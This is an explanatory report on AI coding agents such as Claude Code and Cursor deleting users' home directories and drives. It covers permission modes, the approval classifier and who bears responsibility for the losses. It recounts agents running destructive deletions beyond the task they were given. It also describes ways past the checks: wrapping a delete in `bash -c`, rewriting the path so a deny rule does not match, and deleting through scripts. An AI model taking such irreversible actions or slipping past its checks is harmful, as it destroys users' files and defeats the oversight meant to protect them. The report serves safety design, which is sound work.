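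OpenAI explains that Codex splits a chain such as `git add . && rm -rf /` into two commands, checks each one, and applies the stricter result to the whole line. It does this only if the line consists of plain words and simple operators, with no variables or wildcards. Otherwise, it checks the whole line as a single command, as it would with Ana's line, which contains an asterisk.

Checking each command in a chain shows which programs will run, but not where a relative delete will take effect, because the check happens before the shell starts and `cd` may fail. If both `cd` and `rm` are on the allowlist, `cd shop/dist && rm -rf ./*` and `cd shop/dist; rm -rf ./*` get the same approval, although only the second can delete files in the starting folder when `shop/dist` is missing. Claude Code does account for the change of folder when a command saves its output to a file, and asks the user if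 it can't work out where the file would go.

Cursor's File-Deletion Protection may add a prompt for some of these command lines. Cursor staff had told users that it covered only Cursor's built-in tools, but Cursor now describes it as stopping automatic deletion "including `rm` commands". The description does not mention `rmdir`, `Remove-Item`, or an `rm` later in a chain.

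## Permission modes, and which were on in the reported cases

Whether an allowlist has any effect depends on the permission mode. In Claude Code's bypass mode, nearly every command runs without a prompt, so rules that allow a command make no difference, but rules that block a command still apply. Most of the original reports of the deletions don't name the mode, though people retelling them often assume that the user had turned on a mode like this. Both Claude Code and Cursor have changed their modes and defaults since the first cases.

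### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. The last column of the table below shows how Claude Code responds when it recognises that an `rm` or `rmdir` command would delete a critical path, such as the root or home directory.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | How the user enters it | Response to `rm -rf ~` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads and read-only commands | Shift+Tab, or `--permission-mode manual` at launch | Asks |
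| Accept Edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, in the working directory | Shift+Tab | Asks |
| Plan | Reads, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | Shift+Tab, or `/plan` before a request | Asks or refuses |
| Auto | Most actions, after review by the classifier | The default in a terminal, otherwise Shift+Tab | Asks, then refuses after two minutes |
| Don't Ask | Read-only actions and anything the user has approved in advance | `--permission-mode dontAsk` at launch | Refuses |
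| Bypass | Nearly everything | Only if the user made it available at launch | Asks, then refuses after two minutes |

Until version 2.1.228, Claude Code started in Manual mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most paid plans in that version and on every plan in version 2.1.283. So someone who lost files in 2025 without changing settings or saving approvals should have seen a prompt before the delete command ran.

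Since version 2.1.205, the classifier in auto mode has blocked a recursive forced delete of a variable such as `"$OUT"` if nothing in the conversation it receives assigns the variable a value. Unset variables emptied many Steam users' disks. The classifier never receives the output of earlier commands, so it can't check a value set by that output. The agent can avoid the block by writing the actual path into the command, which the classifier can then evaluate. Before an `rm -rf` that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also runs `git status` and passes the result to the classifier.

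A user can enter bypass mode only if the session was launched with it available, usually through the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. A setting in the user's own configuration file does the same, but Claude Code ignores that setting in a project's files, so opening someone else's project can't switch the mode on. The first time, Claude Code shows a warning and exits unless the user accepts responsibility. Once the user has accepted, later sessions start without the warning. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also refuses to run in bypass mode from the administrator account, except inside a recognised sandbox. This protects system files but not the user's home directory, which the user can delete without administrator rights.

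Bypass mode is easy to enter once it is available in a session. A user pressing Shift+Tab to reach auto mode passes through it. When the user approves a plan in a session that started with bypass mode enabled, one of the choices switches to bypass mode for the rest of the session. In a terminal session with bypass mode available, plan mode also stops enforcing its limits. The model is still instructed to plan without changing anything, but if it runs a delete command anyway, Claude Code prompts the user only if it recognises a critical path or a rule the user wrote requires a prompt.

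### The check on deletions of the root and home directory

Claude Code now interrupts a deletion of the root or home directory, even in bypass mode, if it recognises the command. The December 2025 command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, names the home directory as a target, so it should now trigger a prompt in every mode that can show one. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code blocks the command and sends the model instructions for what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

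Anthropic's account of the modes gives version numbers for several later changes, but not for the introduction of the check. Most of the dates come from *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a page about the flag by the software vendor Morph.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.281 | 23 September 2026 | The prompt expires after two minutes in auto and bypass modes |
| 2.1.288 | 2 October 2026 | A dangerous `rm` inside a `bash -c` or `sh -c` script no longer runs unasked in bypass mode |
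| 2.1.309 | 22 October 2026 | The desktop app and VS Code extension refuse the command at once in bypass mode |
| 2.1.311 | Between 22 October and 6 November 2026 | Users can turn the prompt off in bypass mode |

The prompt therefore existed by September 2026, but these dates don't show whether any of the 2025 users had it. Its coverage was still growing. Until October, the same deletion could run without the prompt in bypass mode if the model wrapped it in `bash -c`, which starts a second shell.

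The check examines the command's text before the shell expands it, so it can't determine the expanded result for certain. It flags `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` because `OUT` might be empty, but allows the guarded form `rm -rf "${OUT:?}"/*`. Claude Code may also ask about a command that contains no `rm` if it might parse the line differently from the shell and the part it couldn't check could contain a removal.

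The check applies only to `rm` and `rmdir`, so a Python script can still empty the home directory, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some `rm` commands. A command it misses is treated like any other, so in bypass mode it runs without a prompt. A user can also turn off the prompt by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS=1` before starting Claude Code in a terminal, and `rm -rf ~` can then run in bypass mode without asking. Anthropic advises doing this only on an isolated machine that holds nothing the user needs to keep.

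On Windows, the rules for PowerShell are stricter. If `Remove-Item` targets a drive root, a folder directly below one, or the home directory, Claude Code refuses in every mode and gives the user no chance to approve. It also refuses any target that is a bare `*` or ends in `\*`. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists a loss that this rule covers, in which the agent ran `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force *` at the root of a repository and destroyed source code that existed nowhere else. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has also refused deletions of the same system folders through cmd.exe, such as `cmd /c rd /s /q C:\Users`. If a misquoted command leaves a bare backslash, the protection depends on whether Claude Code parses the quotation marks the same way as the two shells.

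### Cursor's three run modes

Cursor calls its permission modes "Run Modes". The user chooses one under Settings > Agents > Approvals & Execution, and a team administrator can restrict the choice.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Sandbox | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Commands on the allowlist, commands that can run in the sandbox, and others that the classifier allows | Where available | Yes |
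| Allowlist | Commands on the allowlist and, with sandboxing on, commands that can run in the sandbox | Optional | No |
| Run Everything | Every tool call | No | No |

Auto-review checks a command against the allowlist, then the sandbox, then the classifier, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*. Suppose ana has opened `/home/ana/work` and the agent runs `rm -rf ~/photos`. If `rm` is on her allowlist, the command runs immediately, without the sandbox or the classifier. If it isn't, the classifier decides, because the sandbox doesn't allow the command to write outside the workspace. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent can try another approach. If the agent persists instead, Cursor shows ana an approval prompt.

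Allowlist mode has no classifier, so ana must approve any command that isn't on the list and can't run in the sandbox. In Run Everything, the command deletes the photos unless one of Cursor's separate protections stops it. According to Cursor, File-Deletion Protection can require approval even in a mode that would otherwise run the command.

The middle check, the sandbox, is missing for many of the people who have lost files. On Windows it is available only through WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, so for commands that run directly in Windows, Auto-review goes straight from the allowlist to the classifier. Cursor runs the classifier on small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Anthropic's Haiku as the fallback. The classifier can read files on the user's machine before deciding, which helps when the agent runs a script whose name doesn't show what it deletes.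 Cursor warns that the classifier may allow a command the user would have blocked, and a July 2026 version of its documentation put that warning under a heading stating that Auto-review is not a security boundary.

### The dispute over Cursor's defaults

Cursor's staff have said that Auto-run, an older name for running commands without prompts, is opt-in. That fits Cursor's *Agent Security*, where terminal commands need approval by default, but is harder to reconcile with Cursor's 2026 changes. Cursor deprecated Ask Every Time, the mode that prompted for each command, in version 3.5 on 22 May, and new users can no longer choose it. A week later, version 3.6 introduced Auto-review as the "recommended default". By 23 June, Cursor had rewritten several documentation pages to present Auto-review as the default mode (Tech Dev Notes, *Cursor Docs*, 2026).

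Part of the disagreement is about what counts as Auto-run. Run Everything is still opt-in, since nothing in Cursor's documentation suggests that a session starts in that mode. But if a new user keeps Auto-review, some commands run without asking, even though the user never chose to allow that. Users who want the old behaviour can select Allowlist and leave the list empty, which Cursor presents as equivalent. Sandboxing must also be off, because otherwise supported commands can run without being on the list.

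The same rule explains a complaint that the allowlist no longer restricts commands in sandbox mode. With sandboxing on, unlisted commands can run inside the sandbox without a prompt, though a user who lists `git status` and `npm test` may reasonably expect a prompt for anything else. The list determines which commands can run outside the sandbox. The sandbox allows changes throughout the workspace, so if ana has opened `work`, an unlisted `rm -rf thesis` could delete her thesis without a prompt, but not her photos, which are outside the workspace.

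In *Run mode not respected*, a user objected to a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review" on the card Cursor shows when it asks for approval of a command. Clicking Run with the box still ticked approved that command and also switched the mode to Auto-review for all later ones. Cursor's staff confirmed this and accepted that the card wasn't clear enough about consent, especially for someone who had deliberately chosen Allowlist. They passed the complaint on to the team and said that if a user unticks the box, Cursor remembers that choice.

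Staff responded to the security concern by saying that Auto-review approves only low-risk commands and sends the rest through further checks. This fairly distinguishes Auto-review from Run Everything, but it doesn't settle the complaint. In Allowlist mode, a user gets a prompt before an unlisted delete outside the workspace, but after the switch a classifier may approve the same delete without one. The user may not know about the switch, in which case people reading a later report based on the user's memory of the settings wouldn't know either.

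Another user had the opposite problem and couldn't select Auto-review. According to *Permissions.json allowlists disable Auto-review (with Sandbox)*, writing an allowlist into Cursor's `permissions.json` file made the mode unavailable in version 3.11.19 on a Mac. Cursor displayed a notice that the file disabled Run Everything, but it didn't mention Auto-review. The user argued that this contradicted the documentation, which shows the allowlist and the classifier working together.

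### Claude Code issue 10077

The developer Mike Wolak reported the best-known case outside bypass mode in issue 10077, which he filed in Claude Code's GitHub repository on 21 October 2025. The loss happened on Ubuntu under WSL2, and the logs contained many "Permission denied" messages for system folders. According to Docker, which gives the fullest account, the agent ran `rm -rf` from the root and deleted every file that belonged to the user. Anthropic labelled the issue as a bug and a security matter.

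According to Docker, Wolak stated in the issue that he was not running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Docker blames the permission system, which it says failed to detect that the command would expand destructively "before the user approved it". That wording implies that Wolak accepted a prompt that did not make the danger clear. But Yurukusa reports in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* that the deletion happened with no confirmation dialog.

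The accounts also differ on the target. Yurukusa gives the command as `rm -rf ~/`, which would delete only the home directory. gentic.news also reports that Claude Code wiped Wolak's home directory, but this is weak confirmation because it marks its article as AI-generated and lists a post on dev.to, where Yurukusa published, among its sources.

The log messages support Docker's version. If the shell had expanded `~/` to an ordinary home directory, `rm` would have stayed below `/home` and would not have tried to delete `/bin` or `/boot`. A delete that began at the root would produce the logged errors. Yurukusa also says the user had asked for an old repository to be cleaned up. That request and a command ending in `~/` both appear in the December 2025 case, so Yurukusa probably merged the two incidents. The command that produced these logs was probably `rm -rf /*` or something that expanded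 to it, since `rm` rejects a plain `/`.

The absence of the bypass flag narrows the possible causes, but several remain. Wolak may have approved the command, or approved a similar one earlier and saved the rule. Claude Code's check may also have been faulty and classified the command as harmless. If an approval prompt shows a variable or wildcard, it doesn't show what the shell will put in its place. Docker's phrase "would expand destructively" suggests that the command contained something of this kind, though Docker doesn't quote the command.

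Others have described Claude Code working outside its folder without the flag. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a commenter called mjd recalled that Claude, while supposedly restricting itself to one directory, would still work on a path that used `..` to reach `/etc/passwd`. The commenter has since run Claude Code only in a container. Nothing was deleted, but here too the agent could reach files that the user relied on the permission mode to protect.

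### The modes in ten reported cases

In *Evil Claude Cursor*, a Linux user running a Cursor version built on 25 June 2025 wrote that the agent had deleted the contents of the home folder. yurukusa lists issue 36339, in which Claude Code's `rm -rf` followed a Windows junction and wiped a user profile. Judging by its number, the issue was filed between November 2025 and April 2026.

The CyberSec Guru describes issue 82165, filed after a user, Udaya Kumar P L, asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache under WSL2. A quoting error made the clean-up delete far more than the cache. Claude Code was at version 2.1.204, so the loss happened after 18 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Changelog* dates the earlier version 2.1.114. In the last case, Claude Cowork deleted family photographs. Cowork's permission modes are separate from Claude Code's, and Docker reports that the owner had given permission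 to delete only temporary Office files.

| Date | Tool | System | Command | Permission mode | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Cursor 1.1.6 | Linux | `rm -rf` on the home folder | not stated | – |
| 13 August 2025 | Cursor | macOS | `rm -rf ~ && ls -la` | not stated; ran without confirmation | fegome90-cmd |
| 21 October 2025 (issue filed) | Claude Code | Ubuntu, WSL2 | `rm -rf` from the root | bypass mode off | Wolak, according to Docker |
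| 28 November 2025 (issue filed) | Claude Code | not stated | `rm -rf ~` | not stated | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Code | macOS | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | not stated | – |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Claude Code | Windows | `rm -rf` through a junction | not stated | – |
| Early 2026 | Claude Cowork | macOS | `rm -rf` in a script | not stated | – |
| 15 June 2026 | Cursor | Windows | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"…\""` | not stated; ran without confirmation | The user |
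| Mid-2026 | Cursor | Windows | `rmdir /s /q`, D: drive | not stated | – |
| After April 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.204 | WSL2 | `rm -rf /*` | not stated | – |

The December 2025 case is the one people most often connect with bypass mode. According to the account of the stray tilde above, the user had that mode on, but the post as copied in *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* gives the request, the command and the losses without mentioning a mode. Willison (2025) quoted only Claude's explanation of the command.

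Commentators brought up the flag. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter contrasted safer ways of working with "YOLO-ing with a flag that literally has 'dangerously' in its name". Docker discusses the flag at length in its article on the case and describes running with it as "exactly how" such a deletion destroys a system, but never says that this user had turned it on. It is plausible that the user had, because Claude Code started in Manual mode at the time and a user who read the prompt might have noticed the `~/`. But a hurried user might have missed it at the end of a line of ordinary folder names.

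Two of the Cursor users said the command ran without confirmation. fegome90-cmd wrote that it came without warning, and the user who lost a C: drive complained in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* that destructive commands "auto-run with no confirmation". Neither statement proves that Run Everything was on. In August 2025, an allowlist entry could have had the same effect. By 15 June 2026, Cursor had been recommending Auto-review for two weeks, and on Windows its classifier could have approved the command to run without a sandbox.

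In *Evil Claude Cursor*, the words "Yolo modeee" appear after the report. "Yolo" is a nickname for letting an agent run everything without asking for approval. It isn't clear whether the person who lost the files wrote these words, or whether they describe the session or are a joke about it.

None of the ten cases is known to have involved a bypass mode. In one, bypass mode was reportedly off. In two, the deletion ran without confirmation, but nobody named the mode. The accounts of the other seven don't establish which mode was on. Some of those seven users may well have turned the prompts off, since many people work that way. But the cases can't support the claim that these deletions happen only to people who turn the prompts off, and Wolak's report, if accurate, contradicts it.

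## Whether approving a command authorises what it deletes

When someone reports losing a home directory to a coding agent, other users often reply that the loss was the person's own doing. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The user approved the command or switched the approval prompts off.
2. Anyone who does either of these accepts whatever the agent then runs.
3. The user should therefore bear the loss.

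The argument is strongest against someone who ran Claude Code in bypass mode. The flag has "dangerously" in its name, and Claude Code makes the user accept responsibility before the first such session. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that skipping permissions can have destructive results and advises against it outside isolated environments. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* tells users always to run these sessions in a container, virtual machine or sandbox, because isolation protects the system when there are no prompts. Programmers also knew to keep backups long before agents existed. Someone who ignored all this on a computer holding the only copy of their photographs took a risk Anthropic had described so that they would be interrupted less.

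Even a user who chose to skip permission prompts may have stopped seeing the warnings long before the loss. Composio's *Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions* suggests a short alias for the command so that the user never has to type the flag again, and its author blames that convenience for their own "disaster".

### Users who did neither

The first premise is true of many people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

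Now that auto mode is the default, someone who installed Claude Code and changed nothing can lose files if the classifier allows a bad delete. That user never saw the command or chose to stop seeing commands.

It is less clear what a saved rule authorises. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow Python or Node, which run whatever code the agent gives them, so Anthropic considers such rules nearly equivalent to allowing everything. A user who allowed Python so that the agent could run tests has also allowed a Python script that empties the home directory, probably without thinking of it. Auto mode does not apply these broad rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just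 be tired of being asked.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. They listed the user's review of commands as a cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. The user's review may also have been a cause in some of the other 185, because a report may leave out how the command came to run.

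### The deletion of 27 May 2025

On 27 May 2025, a Cursor user on Ubuntu asked the agent to remove unneeded test scripts from a project folder. The user had auto-run on for some actions, but the agent asked before deleting files, and the user approved the deletions one by one. After a few deletions, the agent asked to remove one more file, and `rm -rf ~/` ran. It deleted the user's home directory, including about six hours of recent work.

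The user, who was new to programming, posted a friendly report on Cursor's forum asking for safeguards and for account credit for the lost hours. One member replied that Cursor should not have to pay for the user's mistakes. A more sympathetic member listed settings that could have helped and concluded that the user's own choices had affected the files. The user agreed that more frequent backups would have been wise, but maintained that no assistant should run such a command without "explicit, informed consent".

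The post does not give the wording of the last prompt, and the argument depends on it. The prompt may have shown `rm -rf ~/`, and the user may have approved it out of habit after a run of harmless deletions. It may have named one test script while the agent ran something else. Or the command may have run under the part of auto-run that was switched on. The user recovered the full sequence of commands from the disk and sent it to Cursor, but did not post it.

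Whichever of these happened, the user had agreed to some things and not to others:

- **The task.** The user wanted the agent to remove test scripts, and said so.
- **The command's text.** The user agreed to this only if the prompt showed `rm -rf ~/`.
- **The effect.** The user did not agree to lose the home directory.

Under the second premise, agreeing to a task, to a command's text and to the command's effect are all one act of consent. But agreeing to a task lets the agent choose the command without extending consent to files unrelated to the task. Agreeing to a command's text is closer to agreeing to its effect, if the user can work out the effect from the text.

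### What a prompt tells its reader

How much a reader has to know varies a great deal from one command to another.

| Command in the prompt | What the reader needs to know to foresee the deletion |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~/` | That `~` stands for the home directory |
| `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | The same, after reading to the end of the line |
| `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` | The value of `OUT` in the shell that will run the line |
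| `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\ana\work\shop\build\""` | How PowerShell and cmd.exe each treat `\"` |
| `python3 clean_up.py` | The contents of the script, and which folders are junctions |

A user who approves either of the first two commands has seen the words that cause the loss, so the second premise is somewhat convincing for those two, but hardly at all for the last two. The command that wiped drives on Windows named the right folder in full, so a careful reader would have had good reason to approve it.

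*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products on the market consist of a raw command on a single line, the form that tells the user least. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Codex, asked to replace one word in a file, requested approval for a one-line script that tested whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that edits files in place. A user who chose it would have allowed later edits to other files without seeing them.

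In bypass mode, there is usually no command text for the user to approve. The user accepts a risk in advance, which may be a good reason for them to bear the loss, but accepting a risk is not the same as asking for the result. Anthropic does not treat the bypass flag as consent to everything either, since it keeps the prompt for `rm -rf ~` as a "circuit breaker against model error". Only a user who also turns off that prompt has come close to accepting the loss of a home directory in particular.

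### How carefully people read

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which makes it more likely that they approve commands out of habit. But a plan gives users more to disagree with, so the difference in rejection rates may have more than one cause.

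The same article describes an experiment on attention, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment, so people may refuse more often when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, and does not say how many of the commands were deletions.

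Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee, who recalled an agent asking to delete the C: drive, usually responds to deletion requests by asking why and, if there is a good reason, deleting the files by hand.

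Clearer wording may not stop people from approving actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. One group first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four plainly worded consequences, such as "delete something", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Nothing real was at stake, and some participants may have been happy with the extra actions, but approval in this study was poor evidence that an action belonged to the task.

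Experienced users seem to rely less on prompts and more on stopping the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more. This is a sensible way to supervise code edits, which the user can reverse, but it works badly for a recursive delete, which can remove 200,000 files in under a minute.

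These results weaken the second premise, but the user still bears some blame, because clicking through `rm -rf ~/` is careless. However, the company that designed the prompt can predict this carelessness, and Anthropic has measured it. Users also have few good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) observes that commercial agents often offer only a choice between many prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can barely control.

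### What Anthropic's reviewer counts as consent

Before each risky action, auto mode's classifier decides whether the user authorised it. Its instructions include roughly the distinctions that the consent argument leaves out. According to Anthropic, the classifier treats everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. The classifier is also supposed to judge an action by its real impact, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier should evaluate the script.

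The classifier bases these judgements on the user's messages and the agent's commands, and does not receive the agent's explanations. A fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, gives only a yes or no. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

Anthropic tested the two stages together on actions from its own employees' work:

| Sample | Size | Result |
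|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 10,000 | The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions | 52 | The classifier missed 17% |

The second sample is small because it is limited to real sessions in which Claude attempted something dangerous and somebody recorded it. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample contains actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed. It also covers more than file deletions. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes deleted branches on a remote server, an uploaded access token and attempted changes to a live database. The 17% therefore does not measure the chance that auto mode will let through an `rm -rf` on a home directory.

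In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. In one session, for example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning a forced overwrite of the project's history. In others, the user had approved one similar action earlier. People who argue that the user consented to a deletion make the same inference when they treat a request to remove test scripts, or a series of approved deletions, as permission for the next command. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

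Later tests give very different figures, depending on the actions chosen:

- In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed.
- Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own modes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.
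- BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of overreaching actions. Some of those actions never reached the classifier; among the ones that did, it missed 70.3%. This is a second-hand account of a test designed to be hard.

The classifier does much worse on vague requests than on plainly dangerous commands, and users often phrase clean-up requests vaguely. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and that it should not replace careful review on high-stakes systems. Anthropic later claimed that auto mode beats manual review, but it was comparing the classifier with typical users, so both statements can be true.

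### Whether the product should refuse

The opposite argument is that the product is responsible. Its makers know that models produce commands such as `rm -rf ~/`. Hardly anyone wants a coding agent to delete a home directory, and a program can recognise many of these commands before they run. On this view, the agent should refuse to run them even if the user approves.

The person who posted *Evil Claude Cursor* had assumed that Cursor already did so. They had asked for "a health check or something mundane" on a fresh installation, and the agent deleted the contents of their home folder. They were more amused than angry. Someone who appears to work for Cursor, since they mentioned an internal tracker, agreed that dangerous commands should be off by default because such commands can harm people who don't know the terminal. But they denied that this was a bug, saying that the agent needs to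 delete files and folders inside the project and that blocking such commands completely could limit what it can do. They proposed leaving the commands off unless the user enabled them.

Cursor's reply is a good argument against banning all recursive deletes. An agent that can't remove a build folder is a nuisance, and such restrictions can backfire. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent then deleted 90% of the project. The reply does not answer the narrower demand, because deleting files inside a project never requires deleting the home directory that contains it. A user who does want to delete the home directory can type the command themselves in a few seconds.

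Folders such as ana's `thesis` or `photos` fall between these two. A fixed list of forbidden locations can't distinguish a folder she asked the agent to remove from one she needs. Refusing every delete outside the project would block legitimate work, but allowing them all would leave her relying on approval prompts, which people rarely read closely.

Both the user and the tool's maker can therefore be responsible for a loss. The user of 27 May acknowledged that they could have kept a backup. Cursor could have stopped `rm -rf ~/` with a simple check that caused little disruption to anyone's work. A user who read the warnings and then turned off every prompt on an unprotected machine has a weaker complaint than one who was answering the prompts. That complaint is weaker still if the agent deleted an ordinary folder that no simple check would have recognised.

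### Approving the effect instead of the command

A product could also ask the user to approve what a command will do. On 27 May 2025, after several steps that had each deleted a test script, the user would then have seen that the next step would delete everything in the home directory.

The effect of `rm -rf ~/` is easy to predict, since the tilde expands to the user's home directory. The effect is harder to predict when a command runs other code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears old output and rebuilds a program. Because each project's Makefile defines what `clean` does, the same command deletes only `build` in one project but deletes the source code and Git history in another.

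The paper compares prediction with its own system, Caper, which runs the command first. Caper takes a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command in that container without network access, and records which files the command changed and what protected data it read. A separate model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

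The researchers wrote 102 tasks for the test. In each, a user makes an ordinary request, such as deploying a project with a supplied tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, but with a tool that performs only its intended function.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
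|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects reduced the harm but not the false alarms. The predicting model could read scripts but not compiled programs, and the approver relying on its predictions blocked every harmless twin that used a compiled program. If each block became a prompt, users would see a warning on most harmless requests of this kind and would soon learn to click through. Observing the effects removed nearly all of these false alarms. The last two rows differ in harm by only four tasks, and the researchers ran each task once, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is safer.

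When the researchers also replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, harm fell from 62.7% of the dangerous tasks to 6.9%. However, they had run auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% figure does not measure the product as Anthropic sells it. The tasks also favour Caper, because the damage is not visible in the command itself.

Predictions should be more accurate for a plain `rm -rf` with a full path than these figures suggest. They would be less reliable for the misquoted Windows commands, because the predicting model could misread `\"` just as the model that wrote the command did. A trial run on a disposable copy would show the deletions starting at the root of the drive.

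Caper can undo a trial run's changes inside its container, but it can't recall a message that has already left the computer, so it cuts off the network. A script may also behave differently the second time it runs, and the approving model can make the wrong decision from the record. The delay is small, at about half a second for an allowed command plus roughly three seconds for the model's decision.

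With Caper, a model still consents on the user's behalf, whereas Zhong and colleagues leave the final decision to the user. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back all the agent's changes until the user has seen a list of the files added, changed, renamed and deleted, and has accepted or discarded the changes. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself, and in the other three the change was still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted users less often than the usual prompts did, without lowering the success rate. A user could accept the changes without reading the list, but thousands of deleted personal files would be harder to overlook there than a `~/` at the end of a command.

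## Limits that hold whatever the agent writes

Users can give a coding agent standing instructions, such as never to delete anything outside the project. These influence which commands the model writes but have no effect on a command that is already running. In the September 2026 case, the agent worked on a copy, as instructed, but its clean-up script still deleted originals through junctions.

Limits enforced by other software still apply when the model makes a mistake. Zed, which makes another code editor with an agent, notes that operating-system restrictions do not depend on the agent following instructions. But some limits rely on recognising a dangerous command from its text, so a dangerous command written differently can get past them.

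Four commands can serve as tests. Suppose ana has opened the agent on `/home/ana/work/shop`, and the shell is in that folder.

| Accident | Command |
|---|---|
| Stray home-directory argument | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` |
| Empty variable before a wildcard | `rm -rf "$OUT"/*`, where `OUT` is empty |
| Climb to the parent folder | `rm -rf ../thesis` |
| Script that descends through junctions | `python3 clean_up.py`, which follows a link from `shop` to ana's photos |

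Junctions exist only on Windows, so on ana's Linux computer the link is a symbolic link.

### Rules that match the command's text

Claude Code users can add the rule `Bash(rm *)` to a list of denied commands. The rule applies even in bypass mode, and Travis Media's *Claude Code Permission Modes* recommends keeping it in the user's own settings so that it covers every project. It would block the first three test commands but not the fourth, which does not contain `rm`.

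A narrower rule interferes less, but a harmful delete command can easily fail to match it. `Bash(rm -rf ~*)` blocks commands that begin with `rm -rf ~`, so it would stop `rm -rf ~/` but not the first test command, where the tilde comes last. The model can also avoid a match by writing the same folder as `$HOME` or `/home/ana`.

Programs other than `rm` can delete files too. `find` does so with its `-delete` option, which Anthropic handles as a special case by offering only one-time approval in the prompt. The same program can also be called by its name or its full path. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code did not apply the same path checks to `/bin/cp` as to `cp` until November 2026.

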